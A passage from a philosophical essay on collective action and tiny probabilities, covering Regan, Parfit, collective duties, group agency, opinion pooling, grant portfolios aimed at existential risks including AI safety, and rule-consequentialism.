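On Regan's theory, then, an operator may credit her group with the 95% only if all 30 million are cooperating. In the second row, her group adds only about 9 percentage points. Suppose she is a discounter who compares what the cooperators add with a threshold of one in a million. Eleven cooperators are enough to pass the threshold if nobody else launches, but 74 are needed if 20 million others launch anyway. If she is the only cooperator and the others launch for their own reasons, she can count only her own chance of making the difference.

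Regan wasn't writing for discounters. His theory makes a difference for an act utilitarian who counts every probability when the systems work only if 20 million operators launch. If each launch has some downside and nobody is launching, every operator acts rightly by act utilitarian standards in staying at home, just as Whiff and Poof do when neither pushes. Twenty million cooperators would instead recognize one another and launch.

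Doing one's part can mean not taking part in the joint project. In one of Regan's examples, at least 60 people out of 100 must take part to produce a benefit of 110 units, and anyone who doesn't take part can produce 1 unit alone. If all 100 cooperate, the best plan has exactly 60 taking part and the other 40 working alone, for a total of 150 units instead of the 110 they would produce if everyone took part.

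### Parfit's one-sentence alternative

Parfit read Regan's manuscript for the publisher and later decided that the problem had a much simpler solution. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that act consequentialism gives the right answer about each person in Regan's case. Poof's choice is part of Whiff's circumstances when Whiff asks what he should do, but not when the two ask what they should do together. So a consequentialist need only add that we act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could have produced.

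If neither pushes, Whiff and Poof each act rightly, but together they act wrongly. Parfit denies that this is a contradiction. Just as several people can be weak individually but strong together, two people can each do the best they can even though the pair could do better.

Parfit's addition concerns what would be right if people knew all the relevant facts. He doesn't think it should guide anyone's decision, because only individuals make decisions. In practice, he thinks each person should do whatever has the greatest expected value given the evidence. With Regan's numbers, Whiff should push if he thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that Poof will. Parfit expects each of them to predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, because that outcome stands out. If a credible joker told each of them that the other wouldn't push, neither would push, but Parfit blames this on the joker,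 not on act consequentialism.

In the draft, Parfit also withdraws his claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people sometimes have to consider the effects of what they do together. He now thinks they never need to, and he gives two reasons for preferring to consider single acts. First, anyone who appeals to a group has to define its members, and Parfit thinks this usually means picking out the people whose own acts have some effect. Second, they have to say how strong each member's reason is, and an equal share of the total is the right measure only if one more contribution does as much as the average contribution. Parfit concedes that thinking about the group may still help psychologically, by reminding people to take small effects seriously.

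The addition therefore gives a discounter little reason to launch. If nobody launches in Asteroid, she can agree that the operators have together acted wrongly, but Parfit's reason for her to launch is still the expected effect of her own attempt, which she ignores. Parfit would say she should count it. He thinks people have to use reasoning to correct their emotions, which can't give very small risks the right weight and so lead some people to refuse to fly and others not to wear seatbelts.

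### Reasons that belong to a group

In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz argues that people can have reasons for action as a group as well as individually. If a group has a reason to act, a member may have a reason to do her part, but only when the others will do theirs. Dietz then argues that a group's reasons to do good can never change what any individual ought to do, although other kinds of collective reason can.

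The case of Whiff and Poof shows why this is plausible. If Poof is going to push, Whiff should push because of the difference he will make, whether or not the pair also has a reason to. If Poof isn't going to push, Whiff shouldn't push alone just because the pair has a reason to. A different kind of collective reason, perhaps one arising from a joint promise, might affect what he should do.

Preventing a catastrophe is a very clear example of doing good. If Dietz is right, Shivani can accept that 100,000 donors have a collective reason to fund AI safety without changing her view of what she ought to do with her $10,000. A discounter might claim to be an exception, since she ignores the effect that would otherwise give her a reason to contribute. But she would then have to explain why the group's reason applies to her strongly enough to outweigh the case for bednets, when she regards her own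 contribution to the group's success as negligible.

Dietz rejects the simple principle that members always share in a group's reasons. Magnus Jedenheim (2019) objects that Dietz's account of when they do has counterintuitive implications, just as that principle does.

Christopher Woodard gives the group's reasons a larger role. He holds that a good pattern of action can give each member a reason to do her part as long as every member could do hers, and Schwenkenbecher (2019) adopts this view in *Collective Moral Obligations*. Each member has this reason even if none of the others is willing, though their unwillingness may weaken it. An operator who expected everyone else to stay at home would still have some reason to launch.

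People risk acting on a pattern that isn't going to happen. Dietz argues, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, that reasons of this kind, combined with a plausible way of weighing them, can lead to disaster. Whiff would cause a small disaster if he gave the pattern worth 10 so much weight that he pushed alone. In the original Asteroid, a lone launch is a small sacrifice with some small chance of success, so the danger is slight. But if 20 million operators have to launch, millions of people could make a useless sacrifice by acting on a hypothetical pattern.

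In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases accountability on participatory intentions, meaning intentions to do one's part in something a group does. He holds people accountable for harms in which they intentionally take part, even if their own actions make no difference. He discusses the firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew had much effect on the destruction.

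Nefsky objects that this leaves the causal inefficacy problem unsolved, because an intention to take part doesn't explain how taking part could help. Kutz's account also applies only partly to existential risk. It may cover someone who works on a project that endangers humanity, because she is already taking part. Shivani, however, is still deciding whether to take part in preventing a catastrophe, and an intention she hasn't yet formed doesn't give her a reason to form it.

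### Can an unstructured group have a duty?

The argument so far is that the operators may have a collective reason to launch. A stronger claim is that they have a duty to launch, even though they have no shared decision procedure. Schwenkenbecher defends collective duties with an example in which two hikers find a third pinned under a fallen tree. They can free him only by lifting the tree together, and nobody else is nearby. Most people think the two of them ought to free him.

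If each hiker asks only what he should do given the other's choice, he concludes that he must lift if the other does. Both can then wait or refuse without breaking this conditional duty. The problem is worse in a larger group. In 2014, a man in Perth, Australia, became trapped between a train and the platform, and dozens of commuters freed him by pushing the train to one side. Any one of them could have reasoned that her help would be unnecessary if enough others pushed and useless if too few did, and that she was unlikely to make the difference.

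Schwenkenbecher thinks people in these situations usually engage in what she calls we-reasoning. This closely resembles team reasoning about what is morally best, but she thinks it can be a mistake not to reason this way. She gives conditions that are jointly sufficient for a collective duty. They apply to each member, assuming the member considers the matter conscientiously.

- She has reason to believe that the collective option is morally best.
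- She has reason to include it among her options.
- She has reason to base her own choice of action on it and is able to do so.
- She has no overriding duty, the task doesn't burden her too heavily, and she and the others are jointly able to carry it out.

One of Schwenkenbecher's examples is almost a two-person version of Asteroid. Two strangers sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each learns that someone elsewhere is trapped under a log, that he will escape if both of them press a button, and that he will probably die if neither does. Schwenkenbecher thinks each ought to press the button, even without knowing what the other will do. The duties she describes are "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations can outweigh them.

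Holly Lawford-Smith denies that the two strangers can have a duty together. As Blomberg and Petersson summarize her objection in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, having a duty to do something requires being able to try to do it, and only a single agent can try. A person or an organized body counts as a single agent, but two strangers in separate rooms do not.

Blomberg and Petersson reply that several people can try together if each tries to do her part. In their example, two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, reach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is in the first room and two are in the second, and the neighbours can save whoever is in a room only if they both go there. They can't talk, but both know all of this. It makes sense to tell them, "You must save the two children!" Each can ask what the two of them ought to do, see that they should both go to the second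 room, and head for it. Blomberg and Petersson conclude that several people have a duty to do something together if and only if three conditions hold.

- Doing it would bring about the morally best outcome available.
- They are jointly able to do it in their situation.
- Each is capable, in that situation, of identifying with the group, reasoning as a member of it and recognizing the action as one of the group's options.

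This is a good reply to Lawford-Smith in a case as simple as the fire. No decision procedure is necessary, because two people who understand the situation will separately reach the same plan. But the reply depends on their ability to do this, and Blomberg and Petersson are sceptical about extending conclusions from small cases to large ones. Agnetha and Benny each know who the other rescuer is, that both of them are needed, what each has to do, and that no other emergency competes for their attention. By contrast, a random set of people from around the world does not have a duty merely because each member is generally capable of identifying with groups.

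The operators in Asteroid come closer to meeting the conditions than Shivani's donors do. The operators all know about the asteroid, each has a defence system, and it is obvious what each should do. The donors may not even agree on what to fund.

Schwenkenbecher is more hopeful about large groups. In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), she discusses "massively shared obligations" to address problems such as global poverty. She thinks large numbers of people could reduce some of these problems by each changing what they do, without much coordination. Her opening examples include the coronavirus pandemic, in which populations slowed the spread of infection by staying at home. Donations are similar in that each person can give separately. But she acknowledges that large, complex problems don't allow the clear conclusions that small rescues do, and that people may have less reason to cooperate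 when they don't know what others will do.

### How able does the group have to be?

Both accounts require the members to be jointly able to do what the duty demands. Schwenkenbecher thinks some tasks are too complex for a random crowd. The crowd then has no duty to carry them out, though it may have a duty to organize itself so that it can. A crowd could carry out other tasks, but the chance of coordination failure is high enough to excuse people for not doing so.

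Joint ability plausibly comes in degrees. If the commuters all push, they may be almost certain, somewhat likely or very unlikely to move the train. If a group with too little ability has no duty, then its chance of success helps determine whether it has one. The collective probability of success would then matter even for someone who doesn't generally discount small probabilities.

The donors' ability, however, is better measured by the proportion of the risk that their money would remove than by their chance of preventing a catastrophe. The operators have about a 95% chance of stopping the asteroid if they all launch, but that asteroid is almost certain to hit if they don't. The donors' chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, which is low partly because the catastrophe itself is unlikely on Kosonen's assumptions, and a fire brigade doesn't become less able to put out fires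 because fires are rare.

| Programme | Chance that it prevents a catastrophe | Proportion of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10⁵ | 1% |
| Pandemic prevention | about 5 in 10⁷ | 1% |
| Asteroid detection | about 3 in 10¹² | 5% |

By this measure, the donors to asteroid detection are the most able of the three groups, although they are by far the least likely to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who says joint ability can be too low to ground a duty therefore has to decide whether 1% is enough. Removing 1% of a risk doesn't sound like being able to prevent it, but one can describe the duty more modestly as a duty to reduce the risk. If Kosonen's estimates are right, the donors are well able to do that. A critic would then have to object to the cost of the reduction rather than to the donors' ability to achieve it.

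Philosophers also dispute whether people's unwillingness reduces what they can do together. Hindriks thinks it can. If Agnetha won't help, Benny lacks something he needs to make his contribution, so the pair can't save the children. Stephanie Collins reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If Benny knows Agnetha is unwilling, he can't rationally try to contribute, much as someone with a fear of heights may be unable to try to climb the Eiffel Tower.

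Blomberg and Petersson disagree with both. If one musician can play the piano and another the flute, they can play a duet, even if both refuse. If one of them, Agnetha, refuses, the other, Benny, loses the opportunity to use his ability, but he still has the ability. A person who doubts that she will finish a project tomorrow is still able to carry it out, and Blomberg and Petersson think the same holds for a group.

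In Asteroid, the relevant probability depends heavily on which side of this dispute is right. Suppose only one operator in a hundred is willing to launch. If unwillingness counts, the group has about a 3% chance of success in the original version and almost none in the version where 20 million must launch. If it doesn't count, the figures are 95% and 100%. I think Blomberg and Petersson have the better view of the group's duty, since otherwise people could escape it by making it known that they won't cooperate. But an operator deciding what to do still has to consider how many others will launch.

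### From the group's duty to one person's duty

Blomberg and Petersson accept that this implies a group can have a duty to do something even if none of its members has a duty to contribute. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use a collective duty to guide Shivani. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is weak-willed and won't go to the second room, even after judging that they should. The pair still has a duty to save the two children, and they are jointly to blame if they don't. But neither has a duty to go to the second room, because going there alone would be pointless.

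Schwenkenbecher ties collective duties more closely to we-reasoning, holding that people have a collective duty exactly when each of them ought to engage in we-reasoning about what to do. Blomberg and Petersson object that this excuses people too easily. In another version of the fire, both neighbours are racists who refuse to help the two children because of their skin colour, and each knows that the other will refuse. We-reasoning would then be pointless for either of them, so on Schwenkenbecher's account they would have no collective duty, although it seems clear that they still ought to save the children.

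In a note, Blomberg and Petersson accept a weaker connection, proposed by Bill Wringe. If a group has a duty, each member has a conditional duty to do her part if the others do theirs. This could help a discounter, because the condition concerns what others do and not her own chance of making the difference. An operator who knew that the other 29,999,999 were launching would have some duty to launch too, even though she would add only 5 in a billion to the chance of success.

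But the condition is hard to apply to a large group. Agnetha and Benny are both needed, so for each of them "the others" means one person. In a group of millions, somebody will always fail to take part. If the duty requires everyone else to contribute, it never applies. If it requires only most people to contribute, its defenders must explain why someone has to add a contribution that the group can manage without. They might say that it would be unfair to leave the work to others, but that is a different reason from the group's chance of success, and it wouldn't apply to Shivani if few of the 100,000 donors were giving.

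### A duty to organize

Collins thinks that only agents can have duties, and that an unstructured group isn't an agent. She explains the same cases by giving each individual a duty to help bring about a group that can act. Schwenkenbecher sets out an earlier version of this account with five conditions.

1. The outcome is morally pressing.
2. Nobody already has a duty to produce it or to take steps towards it, or too many of those who do are failing in that duty.
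3. If each person took suitable steps, they would form a group that could produce the outcome and would have a duty to do so.
4. Each can take those steps at a reasonable cost.
5. Nobody else is going to form a group with a stronger duty to produce it.

When these conditions hold, each person has a duty to take the steps. Once the group exists, it has its own duty and can assign tasks to its members. For the hikers, the first step might simply be for one to call out to the other.

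Blomberg and Petersson doubt that individual duties can replace the collective one. They discuss a later version of Collins's account, on which Agnetha should do what she reasonably can to assure Benny that she will help if he will. The obvious explanation for this is that the two of them ought to save the children, which is the duty Collins wants to do without. If each knows that the other will refuse whatever happens, Collins's account also excuses them both. Collins answers that in real life, people can rarely be sure that they won't persuade someone.

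Although Collins denies that the operators have a duty together, the third condition of her earlier account depends on what they could do together. An operator has to ask what would happen if each of them took steps to organize, even though she controls only her own. A discounter rejects this kind of appeal to the group when deciding whether to launch, and might object to it here too.

She may not need that appeal, because organizing can give her a much better chance of making a difference than launching can. Suppose nobody is going to launch, and she has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading 10,000 operators to do so. If they launch, they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Her chance of saving the Earth by trying to organize them is therefore about 1 in 100,000. This is ten times the threshold of one in a million and a hundred times the chance that her own system will hit.

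## Foundations and research organizations as agents with their own chances of success

The 30 million operators lack a body that can decide what its members will do. An operator who persuades 10,000 others to launch together has started to build one, and a foundation already is one. A foundation can approve a thousand grants as one plan, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is then a feature of one of its options. Shivani has no such option, because she can't choose for the other donors.

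### What makes an organization an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organizations are agents in their own right. Raimo Tuomela, reviewing the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, lists the three conditions they think an agent must meet.

- It has states that represent how things are.
- It has states that specify how it requires things to be.
- It can process both kinds of state, and it acts when the world doesn't match what it requires.

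A foundation can meet all three conditions through its assessments of evidence, its mission and its grants. The 100,000 donors each have beliefs and aims, but nothing combines these into a single decision.

List and Pettit see nothing mysterious in an organization beyond its members. They hold that the members' attitudes fix the organization's, though not always by majority on each point. The discursive dilemma shows why. Suppose three trustees will make a grant for a pandemic warning system only if its method is sound and health agencies will use it.

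| | The method is sound | Agencies will use it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but a foundation that followed the majority in every column would contradict itself. It could instead use a premise-based procedure, voting on the first two columns and deriving the third. It would then make the grant, even though two of its three trustees think the project will fail.

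List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any combination of consistent views among the members, produce complete and consistent group views, treat all members alike, and decide each proposition solely from the members' views on it, using the same method for every proposition. A rule can meet any three of these conditions. List and Pettit give up the last one, so that some propositions take priority over others.

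Under the premise-based procedure, the foundation can reverse its decision even if no trustee changes their mind about the conclusion. Suppose Chloe comes to think that the method is sound but that agencies won't use the system. She and Ben still expect the project to fail, and Amara still expects it to succeed. But most trustees now reject the second premise, so the foundation turns down the grant. List and Pettit take such dependence on the whole pattern of members' views as a sign that the group has a certain autonomy.

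Tuomela replies that individuals still choose the procedure. *Accounting for groups* draws on evidence from an international regulatory board to argue that real groups can violate each of List and Pettit's conditions in ways that are easy to explain by looking at individuals. On this view, something that looks like an irreducible group agent may not be one. But to have a chance of success, a foundation only has to be able to adopt a plan that covers many grants and get its staff to carry it out. It could do this without a mind of its own, even if every fact about it were a fact about its staff.

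### What it means for a foundation to hold a probability

People often talk as if groups assigned probabilities to events. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, gives the example of asking how likely the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee thinks a recession is. The answer could mean several things. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, calls an attitude "aggregate" if it merely summarizes what the members think. An average of their probabilities is aggregate in this sense, and an observer can calculate one for any set of people, including 100,000 donors who have never met. A "corporate" attitude belongs to the group as an agent. A foundation plausibly holds a probability in this second sense if it has adopted the figure through its own procedure and relies on it when deciding what to fund.

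The procedure matters because there are many ways to turn several opinions into one. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, survey the main ones and conclude that no single rule suits every purpose. The choice of rule can decide whether a discounter counts a project at all, for example when three trustees put its chance of preventing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion.

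| Rule | The foundation's probability | Threshold of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling (the average) | about 1 in 30,000 | counts |
| Geometric pooling (here, close to the cube root of the product) | about 1 in 10 million | too small |
| Imprecise pooling (the whole range) | between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000 | unclear |

Averaging the trustees' probabilities keeps a board of up to 99 members above the threshold if just one of them puts the chance of success at 1 in 10,000, even if all the others think success is impossible. Under geometric pooling, the foundation's probability is zero if any trustee thinks success is impossible, so long as nobody is certain of success.

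The discursive dilemma also has a version with probabilities. Suppose one trustee thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is sound and a 10% chance that agencies will use it, while another thinks the chances are 10% and 90%. If both consider the two questions independent, each gives the project a 9% chance of success. But if the foundation averages their answers to each question, it gets 50% for each, and multiplying these gives 25%. The foundation would then be almost three times as confident as either trustee.

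Members may also misreport their opinions. Suppose three officers believe that a project has a 1%, 5% and 9% chance of success. If the foundation uses the average, the most optimistic officer can say 21% and raise the result to her own 9%. With the median, the result is 5% whether she says 9% or 21%. List notes that, under plausible assumptions, the median is known to remove the incentive to misreport.

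A foundation therefore can't find its chance of success just by asking its staff. It has to choose a method for forming a probability, and a discounter on the board can reasonably object if it chose that method to get a favourite project over the threshold.

### A thousand grants

Suppose a foundation makes a thousand grants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If the grants instead all succeed or fail together because they rest on the same hypothesis, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the chance of at least one success is 1 in 1,000, the same as for a single grant.

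Between these extremes, the foundation could divide the grants equally among several independent hypotheses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true.

| Independent hypotheses | Grants for each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | about 1% |
| 100 | 10 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |

In every row, the expected number of successful grants is one. If each success does a separate good, such as curing a different disease, the foundation can expect to do the same amount of good however it divides the money. If one success is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the foundation does far better to spread the grants, because the other 999 successes in the first row would be wasted.

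The grants' success may also depend on something outside the research. Suppose AI developers have a 10% chance of adopting any safety method at all, and each grant has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a usable method. Each grant still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but the foundation's overall chance can't exceed 10%, however many grants it makes.

A foundation that treats chances below one in a million as zero can still have reason to fund grants with smaller chances, if the grants are independent. A thousand independent grants with a 1 in 100 million chance each have a combined chance of about 1 in 100,000. If they all rest on one hypothesis, the combined chance stays at 1 in 100 million. An officer who screened the independent grants one at a time would reject them all, and the foundation would lose a chance it considers worth taking.

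A foundation can commit to a thousand grants, much as the driver can commit to always wearing a seatbelt. It can therefore consider the grants' combined chance of success without anyone having to imagine strangers acting as a group.

This justifies screening the portfolio as a whole, but the foundation still has to weigh each grant. In the original example, the last of a thousand independent grants raises the chance of at least one success by 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 2,700. An officer who credited that grant with the whole portfolio's 63% chance of success would approve almost any proposal.

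### How Coefficient Giving describes its approach

Coefficient Giving is a large funder of work on AI safety, pandemic preparedness, global health and farm animal welfare. It began as a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell and was known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* reports that the organization has investigated over 5,000 grants and directed over $4 billion since 2012.

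Causeartist's profile *Coefficient Giving* lists "hits-based giving" among the funder's methods. This means funding work that may fail, because a few exceptional successes can account for much of the total impact. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes its AI funding as "spreading our bets". The organization has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and it supports work that seems useful in many possible futures. Its funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

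Berger's main example of an early bet is a training programme for AI safety researchers, now called MATS. Coefficient Giving first funded the programme in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, when it was a side project run by some students. The first full version had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people in a cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

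This is reasonable evidence that speculative grants can build a field, though a funder choosing its own examples will naturally pick successes. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of preventing a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving can estimate how many lives its global health grants have saved, but nobody can observe an extinction that would otherwise have happened. Making 200 grants also doesn't give a funder 200 independent chances, because projects with different methods may still all assume, for example, that what researchers learn from today's AI systems will apply to more powerful ones.

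Berger also says that Coefficient Giving has mostly operated as a "marginalist", trying to make an extra dollar do about as much good in one fund as in another. He now wants its staff to take more responsibility for whole problems, partly because many of its best grants were possible only after someone had recruited a founder or helped set up an organization. An officer who asks only where the next dollar will do the most good may never create such an opportunity. But Berger doesn't want to abandon the marginal standard, which he thinks keeps a funder open to people who know more than it does.

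Kosonen supposes, for illustration, that $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, the $157 million has a chance of about 1 in 640,000, just above a threshold of one in a million. The average grant, at less than $800,000, has a chance of roughly 1 in 130 million. The $46 million that Coefficient Giving spent in 2024 has a chance of about 1 in 2.2 million, so a discounter who assessed the programme year by year would have treated it as negligible in 2024 and worth considering the next year. The two years together have a chance of about 1 in 500,000. Even though a foundation controls all its decisions, it has to specify which ones to assess together if it ignores small probabilities.

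### Acting in a role and choosing the role

A programme officer decides how to spend the foundation's money, under its procedure and for its purposes. When she asks whether a grant's chance of success is large enough to count, it is natural to use the foundation's probability of success. If she rejected a grant because her own approval was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, she would be replacing the foundation's standard with one nobody had asked her to apply.

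Collins's *Group Duties: Response to Critics* calls a group a "collective" if its members are united under a decision procedure. Each member must be committed to abiding by the procedure, have some input into it, and be able to act as the group when she carries out its results. If the group has a duty, each member has a duty to use her role to put inputs into the procedure with the aim of getting the group to fulfil its duty. This is more specific than a duty to do her part in the best available outcome. An officer who thinks the board is too optimistic about AI safety should therefore argue for a lower estimate of the chances of success rather than quietly fund something else.

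A foundation's officers don't all have to be devoted to its cause. In *The judicial community and team reasoning* (2022), Gold argues that team reasoning can accommodate authority and members who aren't committed to the shared activity. An officer may approve a grant because it is her job, and the foundation's chance of success is the same as if she had approved it out of concern for humanity. So an organization can replace some of the trust the operators in Asteroid would need.

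A research institute can assign roles so that its researchers don't all do the same work. Suppose a thousand researchers can each test one hypothesis, and one hypothesis has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being right while the rest each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each researcher picks the project most likely to succeed, they all test the same hypothesis, and the institute has a 0.2% chance of succeeding. If its director assigns them different hypotheses, the chance is about 63%. Under that plan, it makes sense for a researcher to take a less promising project. She might choose the same project without being told if she asked what she would add to her colleagues' work, but only if she knew what they were all doing.

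A candidate deciding whether to take the job isn't yet a member, so the foundation's procedure doesn't make this choice for her. If she declines, the foundation may hire someone almost as good. Suppose her judgment would make the $157 million programme 1% more effective than the next candidate's would. On Kosonen's figures, her decision to accept changes the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 64 million. If she ignores chances below one in a million, this won't affect her choice of job. But if she takes the job anyway, perhaps for the salary, she can then approve grants based on a chance a hundred times larger, which is above her threshold.

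This is consistent because she helps the foundation choose a portfolio as an officer, but chooses her own career as a candidate. She can still resign at any time, and when she considers resigning, she is again choosing as an individual. She can use the role to guide how she does the job without it giving her a reason to stay. According to Coefficient Giving, some of the people it is trying to recruit think they could have a comparable impact by working on safety at AI companies, so they are comparing careers rather than portfolios.

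Shivani is in much the same position as the candidate. According to List and Pettit, someone can belong to a group agent by authorizing it to represent her, even if she doesn't actively work for its ends. If Shivani gives her $10,000 to a foundation's pooled fund, she might be said to authorize the foundation, but on Collins's conditions she isn't a member of the collective unless she has some input into its decisions. Whether or not she is a member, the decision to give is her own, and it adds a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, however large the fund is. A donor who keeps control of her money has even less claim to the foundation's chance of success. Coefficient Giving describes one private donor who chooses among its AI safety and farm animal welfare opportunities grant by grant, and so has a separate portfolio.

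### How much to ask of an organization

On Collins's view, a foundation, unlike a set of strangers, can have a duty, provided its decision-making procedure can take moral considerations into account. This duty is in addition to those of its staff. An officer's duty to use her role doesn't require her to make up for the foundation's failures with her own money.

The foundation may have less excuse than a person for refusing to take long shots. Many people think morality lets Shivani keep some of her money for her own life and choose a lower risk of having achieved nothing. A foundation has no family or retirement to provide for. It may owe its staff predictable salaries and its donors respect for the terms of their gifts, but these obligations only limit how it spends its money. They don't show that it should prefer a safe grant because a long shot would probably leave it having achieved nothing.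 The example of Rio and Renzo shows what can go wrong when agents care too much about having achieved something themselves.

### When the organization is also too small

A critic can object that treating foundations as the agents doesn't solve the problem, because one foundation is a small contributor among many, just as Shivani is. Kosonen's pandemic programme costs $250 billion, so even if Coefficient Giving spent a full year's giving of $1 billion on it, the money would have only about a 1 in 550 million chance of preventing extinction. A foundation that ignored chances below one in a million would have to give up pandemic prevention for the same reason Shivani gave up AI safety.

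The objection is correct about discounters who go by the organization's chance. Suppose eleven foundations each spend $90 million on AI safety. On Kosonen's figures, each has a chance of about 1 in 1.1 million of preventing a catastrophe, so each stops funding the work. If they merged, the new foundation would have a chance of about 1 in 100,000 and would make the same grants. It is hard to believe that a merger alone could make the work worth doing. Foundations that maximize expected value don't have this problem.

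But the problem is easier to solve among foundations than among individual donors. Eleven foundations can meet, read one another's published grants and agree to fund a project only if the others do. Collins calls agents a "coalition" if they share a goal and are known to be disposed to work together for it, but have no common procedure. She thinks each member should presume, when reasoning about what to do, that the others will do their part. If some members are known to be pursuing other goals, the rest should do whatever is best given that.

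The foundations could also give a shared fund control of some of their money, and the fund would be an agent with a larger chance of success. Coefficient Giving already does something like this for its donors. In 2025, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. But a foundation deciding whether to join a fund is still outside it, as the job candidate was, and if it considers only the difference its own money will make, it may find that difference too small to matter.

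## Rule-consequentialism and the question "what if everyone did that?"

When an operator in Asteroid stays at home, we can ask what would happen if everyone did that. The answer seems to count against her, since the asteroid hits if nobody launches. The question applies even if she doesn't identify with the other operators, know what they intend or belong to an organization. Rule-consequentialism is a moral theory built on a question of this kind. It selects rules by how good the consequences would be if people generally accepted them, and judges each act by whether those rules allow it.

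Kosonen mentions rule-consequentialism as one possible justification for Collective Difference-Making. She thinks it would presumably imply that the operators should launch, because launching conforms to a rule whose acceptance has the best consequences, and that Shivani should work against existential risks for the same reason. Whether it does depends on which rules one compares and how many people one imagines accepting them.

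### Hooker's ideal code

The main modern version of rule-consequentialism comes from Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On this version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. Hooker explains these conditions in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023).

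Hooker uses expected value because nobody can know which code would turn out best. He considers what happens when people accept a code, not only when they comply with it, because acceptance has effects of its own. For example, people feel safer if they know that their neighbours object to violence. He also counts the burden of teaching a code. Suppose a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it, but teaching it would lose 7 units of good instead of 1. The simple code is then better by one unit. Hooker imagines that about 90% of people accept the code, because a code that everyone accepted and followed would have no use for rules about punishment.

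### Singer's test and Lyons's collapse argument

Marcus Singer's generalization argument, in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), applies the question to one kind of act at a time. If it would be undesirable for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it without a special justification. Singer considers only what would happen if people acted that way, whereas Hooker compares whole codes and includes the burden of teaching them. Kant's related test concerns what a person could will everyone to do.

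The result of Singer's test depends on how one describes the act. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that with a complete description, the test gives the same verdicts as judging each act by its own effects. Suppose that 25 million other operators are launching in the version of Asteroid in which 20 million systems must fire. It would be disastrous if everyone stayed at home. But a complete description of what one operator does when she stays at home includes the fact that more than enough others are launching, because that fact affects what her act brings about. Staying at home while more than enough others launch does no harm, however many people do it, because once too few others are launching, nobody's act fits the description any more.

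Lyons thought this was true in general. The effect of many acts together can differ from the sum of their separate effects only because what some people do changes what others achieve. If the description of an act includes what everyone else does, all the acts that fit it have the same effect, and the value of everyone's acting that way is the sum of those effects. An act therefore fails the test only if the act itself makes things worse.

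This is a problem for a discounter who hopes to use the test to justify relying on the group's chance. In the original version of Asteroid, a complete description of the last launch includes the 29,999,999 others, so under the test she can count only the 5 in a billion chance that she was already ignoring. She can count the 95% chance only if she leaves the others' behaviour out of the description.

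If she doesn't know what the others will do, she has some excuse for leaving it out, since she can't base her choice on facts she doesn't have. All 30 million operators could stay at home without knowing one another's plans, and the asteroid would then hit. But this excuse gets weaker as she learns more, and Shivani already knows that most people aren't funding AI safety.

Critics make a similar objection to rule-consequentialism. If stealing would do more good than harm in some rare situation, a rule against stealing that makes an exception for it seems better than a simple rule. A code with enough such exceptions would require exactly the acts that do the most good. Hooker replies that people have to learn the code and trust one another to follow it. A long list of exceptions is hard to teach, and people are tempted to believe that one of them applies.

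Asteroid shows how this could happen. The rule "launch unless enough others will" seems better than the rule "launch", because it avoids unnecessary sacrifices. But every operator would like to stay at home, so many might persuade themselves that enough others were launching.

### Four rules for the operators

The table compares four rules, assuming that all 30 million operators follow the same one. In the second column, a launch has very little downside. In the third, each launch is as bad as losing 300 lives, and the entries show the net result in lives compared with nobody launching. The last column is for a mugger with a 1 in 10 million chance of having magical powers.

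| Rule | Chance of stopping the asteroid | Net result if launches are costly | Pay the mugger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore your own chance if it is below one in a million | None | 0 | No |
| Always attempt | 95% | A loss of about 1.4 billion | The rule doesn't cover this |
| Maximize expected value | 95% | A gain of up to about 2 billion | Yes, if he promises enough |
| Count your own chance in full if the group's chance is at least one in a million | 95% | A gain of up to about 2 billion | No |

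The first rule does worst when launches have little downside. Expected-value maximizers launch because even the last launch is worth about 40 lives. When launches have a large downside, always launching is worse than doing nothing, because 30 million launches are as bad as losing 9 billion lives. The best result then requires about 10 million launches. Operators who follow either of the last two rules will achieve this only if they predict one another's choices well. A rule of launching with a probability of about one third would come very close without any predictions.

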